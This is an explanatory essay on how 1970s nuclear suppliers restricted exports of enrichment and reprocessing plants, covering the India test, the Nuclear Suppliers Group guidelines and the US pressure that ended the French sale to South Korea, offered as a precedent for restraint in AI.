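# Nuclear export deals given up for nonproliferation in the 1970s, and what they imply for AI

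## What were suppliers asked not to sell, and why?

In the 1970s several supplier states (countries whose firms or agencies export nuclear reactors, fuel, plants or know-how) gave up sales because the buyers might have used the technology to make bombs. The turning point came in May 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. France later dropped sales to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany kept a large contract with Brazil but renounced further exports of reprocessing plants. The United States, which had pressed the others, restricted its own industry. The main suppliers also agreed on common export guidelines. These decisions put orders at risk when reactor builders badly needed them, so the episode bears on whether states and firms would hold back a profitable and dangerous technology such as advanced AI.

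Suppliers were pressed to give up only a narrow part of the nuclear trade, the sale of plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. In an article that survives in the White House's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976) file, Senator Abraham Ribicoff wrote that the United States exported power reactors and their fuel but not these plants, and that other suppliers were breaking with this practice. The line was drawn there because of how a reactor gets its fuel and what it leaves behind.

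### From reactor fuel to bomb material

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, an isotope (a variant of the element) that does not split easily. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits easily. The light-water reactor, the most common type, needs fuel with about 3 percent uranium-235. *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Senate, describes how uranium is made into fuel and used. A mill extracts uranium from ore, a conversion plant turns it into a gas, an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, and a fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into solid fuel. The fuel spends several years in the reactor and then goes into a pool of water to cool.

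This fuel cannot explode like a bomb. A weapon typically takes uranium enriched to about 90 percent, or plutonium separated from everything else. Making either from reactor fuel requires an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and both also have civilian uses.

An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through many stages, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. The same process that makes reactor fuel, at about 3 percent uranium-235, can continue to weapons-grade uranium, at about 90 percent, and most of the work comes early. If no uranium-235 is lost, a plant starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, must remove about 770 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3 percent, and only about 225 more to reach 90 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that producing 30 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one or two bombs, takes about 6,900 units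 of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) starting from natural uranium, but only about 2,500 starting from reactor fuel. About 400 centrifuges, machines that separate the isotopes by spinning the gas, could do the smaller job in a year. A commercial plant serving ten large reactors would have about 200,000. Most plants at the time used an older method, gaseous diffusion, which is awkward to rearrange for making bomb material. Centrifuge plants, then being planned, are much easier to rearrange.

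In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, whether or not the operator wants any. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, mixed with fission products so radioactive that workers must handle everything by remote control. A reprocessing plant separates out the plutonium and uranium by chopping up the used fuel, dissolving it in acid and extracting the two metals with solvents. The uranium can be enriched again and the plutonium made into new fuel, but the plutonium oxide that comes out of the plant could also be used directly in an explosive.

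The quantities are large. One year's used fuel from a pressurized-water reactor, a common kind of light-water reactor, contains about 240 kg of plutonium by the Office's estimate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 8 kg as its "significant quantity", roughly the amount to worry about for one device. So:

240 kg a year ÷ 8 kg per device = 30 devices' worth a year

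Ribicoff gave a figure of 500 pounds (about 227 kg) of plutonium for a 1,000-megawatt plant, which is enough for 28 bombs at 8 kg each. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that 8 kg is an amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. It is not the minimum for a bomb, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, which would double the number of bombs. The calculation also assumes that the country reprocesses everything its reactor discharges.

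Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years builds up plutonium isotopes that complicate bomb design, and these make up about a quarter of its plutonium. Whether such "reactor-grade" plutonium would work in a weapon was disputed throughout the 1970s, according to a 2004 paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that designers would prefer purer plutonium but could make effective explosives with this material. A government could also get purer plutonium by taking fuel out early. After a year of faked reactor problems, the last load would hold only about 70 kg of plutonium, but of much better quality.

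Yet by 1977 no weapon state had obtained its material from a commercial power system, and the World Nuclear Industry Status Report (2024) states that no country is known to use reactor-grade plutonium in its warheads. The fear was that a reprocessing plant would let a country produce weapons material quickly and with a civilian excuse. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007), by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, calls the correlation between owning enrichment or reprocessing plants and trying to build weapons extremely strong. Its lists of owners also include Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have no nuclear weapons, so ownership alone is a poor guide to intent.

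### What the treaty allowed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons renounce them. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article III bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make, use or process it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under IAEA safeguards. These safeguards are inspections and accounting to detect diversion to weapons. The treaty therefore allowed the export of a reprocessing plant under safeguards.

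Buyers cited Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran, a party to the treaty, held that withholding any nuclear assistance violated its rights. Ribicoff replied that Article I forbids the weapon states to help anyone acquire a bomb, and that the treaty did not oblige suppliers to do "foolish things". The text does not settle the dispute, because it makes the right to peaceful use subject to the ban on weapons but does not list the technologies a supplier may withhold.

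Article III was also vague. Suppliers could interpret "especially designed or prepared" differently, and a firm in a strict country could lose orders to a firm in a lax one. Fifteen states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to agree on an interpretation, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee after its first chairman, Claude Zangger. By August 1974, three months after India's test, it had a "trigger list" of items, including reactors and reprocessing plants, whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later grew out of the suppliers' talks in London, gives the three conditions of supply in its history: a promise not to make explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms for anyone to whom the buyer resold the goods.

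The committee's controls had wide gaps. As Anthony and colleagues show, the controls applied only to exports to states outside the NPT. They left out dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses and which a buyer might use to build listed equipment itself. France and Japan, both important exporters, had not joined the treaty and so were not on the committee. The list also set conditions for a sale but gave governments no grounds to refuse one.

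The safeguards that suppliers required did not always cover a buyer's whole nuclear program. Single-project safeguards cover only what a supplier sold and the nuclear material that passes through it, while full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear activities. States without weapons accept full-scope safeguards when they join the NPT, but a state that stayed out could buy on single-project terms, and 13 of the 29 American agreements for nuclear cooperation were with such states. For example, General Electric had applied to sell South Africa two reactors, which the IAEA would have inspected, while the country's own enrichment plant remained closed to inspectors. Single-project safeguards have since become rare, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists only India, Israel and Pakistan under them.

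In the nuclear trade, sensitive technology means plants and know-how for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production, which bring a buyer closer to bomb material. France and West Germany argued that safeguards made their exports of such plants safe, since the agreements also covered any copies the buyer built. But safeguards might not give enough warning. The Office of Technology Assessment found that bookkeeping alone was neither precise nor prompt enough to catch a covert diversion from a large reprocessing plant, although detectors at the exits would help. A government might also renounce its agreement. If it had a reprocessing plant, it might already have separated plutonium at that point, whereas used fuel from a reactor would still need months of work.

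### How India made its device

India needed neither a power reactor nor an enrichment plant. Canada had donated a research reactor, CIRUS, in 1956, and the United States supplied its heavy water, a form of water that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor was older than the IAEA and never came under the agency's safeguards. India built its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay. The journalist Norman Gall reports in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (1976) that senior Indian scientists repeatedly visited the American reprocessing plant in Idaho while Trombay was being built, and interviewed the staff about the technical problems. The visits were part of Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

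Canada had only India's promise of peaceful use, and India maintained that its nuclear explosion was peaceful. The United States did not rebuke India and continued nuclear trade with it. Canada cut off its nuclear exports to India. In 1976 it announced that the boycott would last until India accepted safeguards on all past and future Canadian assistance and pledged not to use any of it for explosions. Ribicoff called Canada the first supplier to put itself at a commercial disadvantage to curb the spread of nuclear weapons.

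The Indian case is an odd argument against selling reprocessing plants, because nobody had sold India one. It is a better argument for full-scope safeguards, which would have covered both the CIRUS reactor and the Trombay reprocessing plant. It also shows the limit of refusing to sell. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many developing countries could build a small reprocessing plant themselves. A supplier that refused could deny them a finished plant, the training that came with it and the civilian explanation for owning one, but it could not permanently prevent them from getting a bomb.

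### A market short of orders

Governments turned to nuclear power after the price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Their enthusiasm faded as construction costs rose sharply, forecasts of electricity demand fell, and public opposition delayed plants in Europe and the United States. In 1975, by Gall's count, American utilities ordered 7 nuclear plants, while 18 were ordered abroad. According to *The International Nuclear Industry*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, most suppliers could build more reactors than their home markets would take.

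Ribicoff estimated that American firms still held about 70 percent of the export market, but their dominance was weakening. Much of that dominance had depended on fuel, because the United States enriched uranium for power plants throughout the non-communist world. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because its plants could not keep up with projected demand. It also downgraded existing contracts for 45 foreign reactors to "conditional", including 10 in West Germany and 2 in Brazil. This made the risk of depending on one supplier obvious to any country that had just been through an oil boycott.

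West German and French builders saw a chance to win orders. Both sold reactors of American design. West Germany's Kraftwerk Union used a design that Siemens had developed under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. The two countries competed on credit, with Bonn giving Argentina a five-year interest-free loan to win an order for Siemens and France lending Spain 90 percent of the cost of a reactor. They also offered enrichment or reprocessing technology with their reactors, as what Gall calls "sweeteners". American firms could not legally match these. The largest such package was West Germany's 1975 contract with Brazil.

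The plants made little sense for the buyers as fuel businesses. According to *The International Nuclear Industry*, the smallest economic reprocessing plant would serve about 25,000 megawatts of reactors, and Brazil was aiming for only 10,000 by 1990. This looked suspicious to many in Washington, but a government whose fuel contracts had become conditional also had an honest reason to pay extra for independence. Because the same plant could serve either fuel independence or a weapons program, suppliers could not tell from the order which one the buyer wanted.

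It was also unclear whether a refusal would achieve anything. The economist Paul Joskow argued in *International nuclear industry today* (1976) that an American embargo would probably fail because the United States had lost its monopoly and even lagged in reprocessing, so other suppliers would step in and sell more. He also warned that an embargo could wreck the NPT by breaking its promise of access to peaceful technology. He proposed instead that the suppliers agree to regulate the trade.

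### Three kinds of forgone sale

A forgone sale is one that a government refuses, cancels or renounces in advance even though a buyer wants it. The timing of the decision affects both the cost of forgoing the sale and the chance of measuring that cost later.

- Refused before signature: the government turns a buyer down, or forbids its firms to bid. The American refusal to export reprocessing plants worked this way. No contract price exists, so any estimate of the loss rests on guesses about what the buyer would have paid.
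- Cancelled after signature: the government withdraws from a commitment, as Canada did with India and France later did with Pakistan. There is usually a price to point to, but the supplier may also owe compensation and lose the trust of other customers.
- Renounced for the future: the government announces that it will make no more sales of a certain type, as West Germany did with reprocessing plants. The loss may be large, or nothing at all if no further buyer would have come.

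Some lost orders fall outside all three. A Westinghouse spokesman complained that the company had Brazil's next reactors "pretty well" secured until Washington stopped guaranteeing their fuel. Gall doubts the orders were that certain. Washington stopped the guarantees because the Atomic Energy Commission had run short of enrichment capacity, not because it feared a Brazilian bomb.

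## How did rival suppliers agree on common export rules?

American officials proposed talks among the nuclear suppliers two months before India's test, partly for commercial reasons. *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), from the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee, began as a review of exports of highly enriched uranium, which fuelled a new type of American reactor and can also be used in bombs. The committee, made up of senior officials from several agencies, found this too narrow because many countries would soon have large amounts of plutonium and enrichment technology was spreading. Since 1972 American firms had needed specific permission to help build enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants abroad, and the committee wanted other suppliers to adopt similar controls.

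American officials worried about undercutting, in which a supplier wins a sale by asking for weaker conditions than its rivals. Several members of the Zangger Committee still made their final acceptance of its trigger list depend on France. The officials warned that the whole arrangement could collapse if France sold the listed items without safeguards. They expected "no major economic penalty" for the United States from common rules, since American firms already worked under most of them. They thought common rules might even save some American sales, although a few buyers would find the rules too burdensome and decide not to buy.

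### Kissinger's decision

India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 strengthened the political case for common export rules. According to American files in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister in June that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since they had not stopped India from using American heavy water. The files also show that in July his staff named France's lack of cooperation as the greatest potential obstacle to export controls.

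On 2 August Kissinger decided to go ahead, starting with approaches to Moscow and Paris. He had been dismissive of the NPT under President Nixon. He argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America, so he wanted the other suppliers to share the work rather than have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote". His advisers offered him a large public conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the meeting.

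The American invitation set out five points. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn largely from British archives, gives them in full. In short, suppliers would:

1. cooperate with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use
2. supply nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards
3. apply "special restraint" to weapons-grade material and to enrichment and reprocessing technology
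4. require buyers to protect materials and plants physically, for example against theft
5. possibly set stringent conditions for sensitive sales to regions where they would add to the risk of conflict

### Why France was pivotal

The Soviet Union was fairly easy to recruit. It exported little nuclear equipment at the time, but it had co-sponsored the NPT with the United States. By December 1974, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had agreed to attend a meeting. West Germany would attend if all the key suppliers did, so its attendance depended on France. Japan had not answered, and American officials thought it was also unlikely to join without France.

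West Germany's condition made commercial sense. According to Sarkar (2019), *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, the French share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 percent in 1965–69 to 18 percent in 1975–79, and the West German share rose from 7.5 to 20 percent. If West Germany had accepted rules that did not bind France, it would have risked losing orders to a close competitor. European law was a further complication because the European Community's treaties barred members from restricting trade with one another. A West German or Belgian component might therefore have gone to France without conditions and from there to a buyer outside the NPT.

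France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and judged each nuclear export case by case. Its diplomats feared both joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and looking like a "renegade" on proliferation. American officials thought France still had reasons to cooperate. More nuclear powers would erode its status, new enrichment plants would compete with the one it was building, and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States. The Americans did not know that the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had also become more worried about proliferation. President Ford asked him to join the suppliers' talks when they met in Martinique in December 1974.

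### What France obtained

The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied in April 1975 with a request for assurances. George Vest, the State Department official who handled the negotiations, passed it to Kissinger in *French Foreign Minister's Response on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1975). Kissinger gave the assurances to the French ambassador on 18 April and confirmed them in a letter, though each one weakened the eventual rules in some way. The seven governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union) first met in London a few days later. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council* reported general agreement that buyers must promise not to make explosives with what they bought.

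The group worked by consensus, so any one government could block a rule, and the group could adopt only what its most reluctant member would accept. French officials predicted that the result would be "the least common denominator", and Vest conceded that this was the nature of such talks. The final guidelines kept the veto by requiring unanimous consent for any change.

The suppliers negotiated common rules on the assurance that these would not affect signed contracts. That exempted the sales that alarmed Washington most, France's reprocessing plant for Pakistan and, from June 1975, West Germany's package for Brazil, so the United States had to argue about these with each government separately. The assurance also gave suppliers a reason to sign contracts quickly, before the rules were ready.

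The suppliers kept their rules confidential, so exporting firms could not follow them and outsiders could not hold a government to them. Buyers learned of the talks from leaks. After the *Financial Times* described the negotiations in October 1975, officials worried that they would lose France's cooperation because of the article, according to the archive summary of a British file, *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023).

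Stewart found that France also ruled out any permanent institution. The group therefore had no standing body to keep it going when its members lost interest after 1977.

Kissinger probably had little choice. West Germany and Japan would not have joined without France, and an agreement among the remaining four suppliers would have left out the two whose exports were growing fastest. Historians can't easily judge how much less France would have settled for, because the French state has closed its nuclear records and they have worked mostly from American and British files.

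### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

The sharpest conflict came at the third meeting, in September 1975. Canada, whose reactor had produced India's plutonium, wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards. France would require safeguards only on the project being supplied. French officials said anything more was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that, like France, had rejected the treaty.

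France was almost alone in resisting full-scope safeguards. British officials estimated before the meeting that four of the seven suppliers supported them and that two more would go along if France did. But the suppliers made decisions by consensus, so France could block the proposal by itself.

French diplomats offered an alternative called the "contamination" principle, which they described to the Americans in talks reported in U.S. Embassy London's *French-U.S. Consultations on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1975). Safeguards would follow the nuclear material, so if a buyer took used fuel from an imported reactor to its own reprocessing plant, that plant would come under inspection too. The French called this "the practical equivalent" of Canada's proposal, but it would have been equivalent only for a country that mixed its imported and home-made programs. A government that built a second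 reactor, fuelled it with its own uranium and kept the two programs separate could still have made plutonium without inspectors. An August 1975 letter that Stewart quotes from the British files shows some hope that France would find even contamination unattractive once it saw the full implications. The hope was that France might then accept a compromise in which only sensitive exports triggered full-scope safeguards, but it did not.

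The United States stayed out of the dispute, although its own five-point paper had contained the substance of full-scope safeguards. Kissinger had promised that no major supplier would be isolated, and he would not risk losing France so soon after winning it over. At lunch in Ottawa that October, he told Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, that "an effort must be made", but his own delegation was declining to make one. Trudeau complained of "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and so pressed ahead with sales. Canada gave way. A British compromise satisfied nobody, and the suppliers promised only to reconsider the safeguards requirements jointly "whenever appropriate".

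### The guidelines of November 1975

The delegations finished the main text in early November 1975, and a working group settled the trigger list at the start of December. Each government adopted the guidelines as its own policy rather than by treaty, and they have no force in international law. The IAEA made the text public in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), and Stewart found that the 1975 version already contained its main elements. Nearly every provision contains the word "should", but some set a condition that a sale must meet, while others leave the decision to the supplier.

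| Subject | What the supplier should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Sell only after a formal government promise that excludes any nuclear explosive device | Condition |
| Physical protection | Agree with the buyer on levels of protection against unauthorized use | Condition |
| Safeguards | Sell listed items only under IAEA safeguards, and consult the other suppliers before any exception | Condition |
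| Copies of sensitive plants | Obtain safeguards on plants of the same type that the buyer builds during an agreed period of at least 20 years | Condition |
| Level of enrichment | Have the buyer agree not to enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent | Condition |
| Resale | Require the same promises from the next buyer, and keep a right of consent over sensitive plants, heavy water and weapons-usable material | Condition |
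| Selling enrichment or reprocessing plants | "Exercise restraint", and encourage multinational participation | Judgment |
| Handling of plutonium and other weapons-usable material | Try to obtain a say over reprocessing, storage and use, where "appropriate and practicable" | Judgment |
| Sensitive cases | Consult other governments "as each deems appropriate" | Judgment |

The promise about explosives covers "peaceful" explosions as well as weapons, which removed the excuse India had used. The rule on copies dealt with a harder problem, because the Zangger Committee's list covered equipment but not know-how, and a buyer could study an imported plant and build another. Proving that the second plant was a copy would be nearly impossible, so the suppliers didn't require proof. If a country bought a reprocessing plant that used solvents and opened another of the same type within the period, the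 suppliers would presume that the new plant used the transferred technology, and the country would have to admit inspectors.

The guidelines were weakest on the question that had started the talks, whether to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants at all. The United States had wanted to require supplier involvement in exported plants, but after strong opposition the guidelines only encouraged it. They called for "restraint" without defining it, listing excluded countries or setting a test that a sale could fail. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that in March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant was in keeping with the London principles. He had a fair case on the wording. Governments could still go further in private than the text required. In January 1976, Elliott and Marcum (1976), two members of the National Security Council staff,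 reported that France had apparently decided to export no more reprocessing technology.

Like the Zangger Committee's list, the new trigger list left out dual-use goods. Inverters, for example, are electrical devices used in lifts and many other machines, but certain high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges. British officials called these "grey area" items. Treating every order as suspicious would penalize British exporters, but trusting the buyer's stated purpose might let the goods reach a weapons program. The suppliers knew about this gap when they wrote the list, and Pakistan later used it to buy unlisted goods.

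Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

### What a common rule changes for a seller

A supplier loses much less by insisting on safeguards if its rivals insist on them too. In an invented example, two firms bid for an order that would bring $100 million in profit. If they offer the same terms, they have equal chances of winning, so each can expect $50 million. If only one firm insists on safeguards that the buyer dislikes, that firm can expect almost nothing, and the buyer still gets its plant without safeguards. If both firms insist, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the buyer then drops the project, each can expect $45 million. Each firm then loses $5 million by being strict, instead of the almost $50 million it would lose by being strict alone.

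Refusing to sell is different, because if both firms refuse, both earn nothing, and either could gain the whole $100 million by selling after all. Agreement makes refusal more effective, since the buyer has no other supplier, but refusal is still expensive. This may be partly why the suppliers accepted firm conditions on safeguards but only "restraint" on the sale of sensitive plants.

The guidelines also provided no way to check what a supplier was doing and no penalty for a supplier that broke them. They did offer some protection to a supplier that punished a buyer. If a buyer exploded a nuclear device or broke its safeguards agreement, the suppliers were to consult promptly, and until they had finished, none was to do anything that could undermine another's measures. Canada had no such protection in 1974, when it cut off India and the United States went on trading. The guidelines did nothing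 about sellers outside the group.

### The charge of a cartel

An agreement among sellers not to compete on conditions looked like a cartel to many buyers. Sarkar recounts that Iran, Brazil, Yugoslavia and others said the London group violated Article IV of the NPT by adding conditions to the access the article promised. Brazil had not signed the treaty, so it could make this argument only on behalf of other countries. The nuclear industry also objected, because it expected buyers to cancel orders. West European governments suspected that Washington was using nonproliferation to win back the market share it was losing. The American plan of March 1974 gives this suspicion some support, because it listed protection against lost sales as one of the benefits of common rules.

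In most of the letters that accompanied the published guidelines, the suppliers acknowledged the need to develop nuclear power to meet the world's energy requirements. One of their stated aims was to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". France had made a similar argument during the talks. It was willing to harmonize rules so that no supplier could gain commercially by relaxing them, but it did not want a body like CoCom, in which the Western allies could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

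The guidelines left suppliers free to compete on price, credit and quality, and did not fix prices or divide up customers as an ordinary cartel would. The archive summary *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023) describes a consensus in December 1975 that nobody should use the right of consent for commercial advantage. But the complaint about haves and have-nots was fair, because the rules covered only sales to states without nuclear weapons, and no state that was mainly a customer had a say in writing them. Stewart found that Britain's aims for the talks included protecting its position as a nuclear-weapon state and sparing its own industry unnecessary burdens.

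### New members, a halt and a revival

In 1976 the group admitted Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Switzerland was also invited but waited until it had ratified the NPT. The members considered Australia, which had uranium to sell, but feared that they would then also have to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. They discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but did not reach a decision.

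The suppliers still could not agree on full-scope safeguards after their group grew. Britain proposed them again in November 1976, and most delegations agreed, according to the summary in *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy*. President Carter, who took office two months later, reversed Kissinger's policy and lobbied for full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany refused. French officials spoke of leaving the group, arguing that it had "fully achieved" its objectives, and American diplomats had to persuade them to stay.

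At their last full meeting of the decade, on 20 and 21 September 1977, the members agreed to let the IAEA publish the guidelines, largely to answer complaints about a "secret cartel". The agency published them in February 1978. The letters from the 15 governments show that the common policy was uneven. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they did not yet have the laws to control technology transfers fully. Italy added that its undertaking could not limit its obligations under Article IV. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland called for full-scope safeguards, which put the communist members closer to Canada's position than France was.

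Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France expected developing countries to react badly, and the Carter administration had turned its attention to an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle that included buyers. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's nonproliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had in effect put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. The full group did not meet again for more than 13 years, though the guidelines continued to attract governments. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) lists letters from 12 more governments, from Australia in 1978 to Romania in 1990.

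The Gulf crisis of 1990–91 exposed a secret Iraqi weapons program, which led the group to meet again in The Hague in March 1991. France decided that year to join the NPT, which removed its old objection to full-scope safeguards. In 1992 the group made these safeguards a condition of significant new exports to states without nuclear weapons and adopted separate guidelines for dual-use goods. It also arranged annual meetings and a system for reporting denied licences, so that each member could see which buyers the others had turned away.

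Stewart concludes that the group became a working regime only at this point, and that regular meetings in the 1980s would probably have helped coordinate controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. The National Security Archive gives the early group more credit, describing it as a lasting supplement to the NPT and the IAEA. Both judgments can be right if the 1975 guidelines mattered mainly as a common minimum for safeguards. In 2008 the members exempted India from the full-scope requirement. They tightened the wording on enrichment and reprocessing plants but kept the old principle that suppliers should follow "a policy of restraint", according to the amended text reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre.

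## How was the French sale to South Korea stopped?

South Korea gave up its contract for a French reprocessing plant in January 1976, after about seven months of American and Canadian pressure. France had already told Washington that it would not object if South Korea cancelled, so France did not have to break the contract itself.

### The plant and the contract

South Korean officials first looked for reprocessing technology in the United States and Japan in January 1972, but American opposition ended the effort. They turned to France in May, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), which draws partly on South Korean archives. The French atomic energy commission (CEA), a state body that ran nuclear exports, signed a non-binding memorandum with Seoul in October 1974. The engineering firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles signed the construction contract on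 12 April 1975, six days before Kissinger gave France his assurance about signed contracts.

American officials calculated that the plant could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted running, about a twelfth of what one large power reactor discharges. That is a small amount for a fuel business, but enough for two or three bombs a year at 8 kg each.

*Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, the memos Lodal and Elliott wrote for Kissinger in the summer of 1975, gives no price for the plant and mentions only the $4 million or so that the French firm had already spent. The full contract was presumably worth more.

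By September 1975 the IAEA had approved a safeguards agreement for the sale. In October the firm drew up a list of technicians and prepared to design the plant, but it still needed the French government's approval.

### What Washington knew about Park's program

President Park Chung-hee had reasons to doubt American protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea, and in April 1975 South Vietnam collapsed. That June Park told *The Washington Post* that his country would have to develop a nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

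American officials had suspected South Korea before the interview. In July 1974, the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defense planners wanted to be able to make nuclear weapons eventually. In November, a report for Kissinger stated that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. According to the report, South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it violated safeguards. An interagency study in January 1975 estimated that developing weapons and missiles could take up to ten years. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents, notes that the CIA still keeps this study secret. Much of the public evidence is therefore second-hand.

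Officials also disagreed about Park's intentions. Most of the State Department bureaus involved were convinced that he was seeking a weapons capability. The bureau responsible for scientific affairs thought that he might not yet have decided to build a bomb and might only want to be able to make one quickly. *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing* (Lord and Miller, 1975) records a dispute over whether to share this doubt with the allies. The science bureau warned that Congress would want to suspend all nuclear cooperation with South Korea if it heard only that Park was seeking a weapons capability. The other bureaus feared that mentioning the doubt would weaken their case in Paris and Ottawa. The disagreement mattered little for the French sale, because Park needed the plant for either purpose.

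### The first approaches

American officials began by telling South Korea in June 1975 that the two countries' nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing used fuel from American-supplied reactors. Lodal and Elliott privately called this a "tortured interpretation", but South Korea accepted it within weeks. Canada, which was negotiating to sell reactors to South Korea, obtained a similar right. South Korea would then have had almost no fuel it was allowed to reprocess in the French plant, unless it also bought reactors from France or another supplier.

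American officials wanted to talk to Canada and France before asking Seoul to drop the plant. In a cable of 10 June, the State Department (1975) said it hoped for Canadian support and wanted France to understand that it was not seeking commercial advantage. It also told the embassy that Congress might block a loan from the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances purchases of American goods. The loan was for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Two members of Congress had agreed to postpone hearings on it but were still worried about the French plant.

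Kissinger hesitated, and State Department officials wondered whether he thought the plan put too much pressure on "an already uncertain ally". Lodal and Elliott pointed out that the suppliers' rules then under negotiation would be much less strict than Washington's demands on South Korea, so Seoul might cancel the French contract and later buy a similar plant from West Germany under those rules.

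Kissinger approved the request in August. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked the South Koreans to cancel the purchase and offered to support talks on a reprocessing plant shared by countries in the region. The acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused on 8 September and again on 23 October. He said that the French plant was only for study and that cancelling would damage South Korea's credibility with France. His government was willing to let Americans inspect it.

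South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, was less sure of the case. In October he argued to the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, that the plant was too small to produce weapons material. When the Americans told him it could produce 20 kg a year, Hahm admitted that the point was "devastating". He added that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

### The comparison with Japan

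South Korean officials asked repeatedly why Japan could reprocess and they could not. Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT, while South Korea had ratified it that spring. Sneider reported that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

The Americans replied that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more promising, and that it had a much bigger nuclear program to serve. Sneider also told Lho that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, whereas a plutonium plant in South Korea would provoke reactions from North Korea, China and the Soviet Union. Another official, Myron Kratzer, told a South Korean visitor that Washington objected to any plutonium plant in South Korea, even one under inspection.

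This was a reasonable argument about security, but it did not resolve the legal complaint, because the NPT does not give a party fewer rights for having a dangerous neighbor. The State Department's own science bureau questioned how far the United States could "legitimately go" in pressing a treaty member to abandon a small plant consistent with peaceful use. The Americans had a better justification in their intelligence about Park's intentions, but they did not give it when they first asked Seoul to cancel.

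### The $249 million threat

After the second refusal, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, gave Kissinger four main options:

1. accept the plant, with American access and limits on the plutonium
2. ask Park to postpone it for two to five years
3. press harder for cancellation, with Canadian and French help
4. do the same and also ask France to cancel

Sneider favored a postponement of two or three years, during which Washington would show that it understood Park's interest in a future weapons option. Habib and Lord rejected this because it would seem to condone a bomb. They were also wary of relying on American inspectors, since Israel had restricted inspections of its Dimona reactor so heavily that the United States eventually gave them up. On 2 December Kissinger chose the third option.

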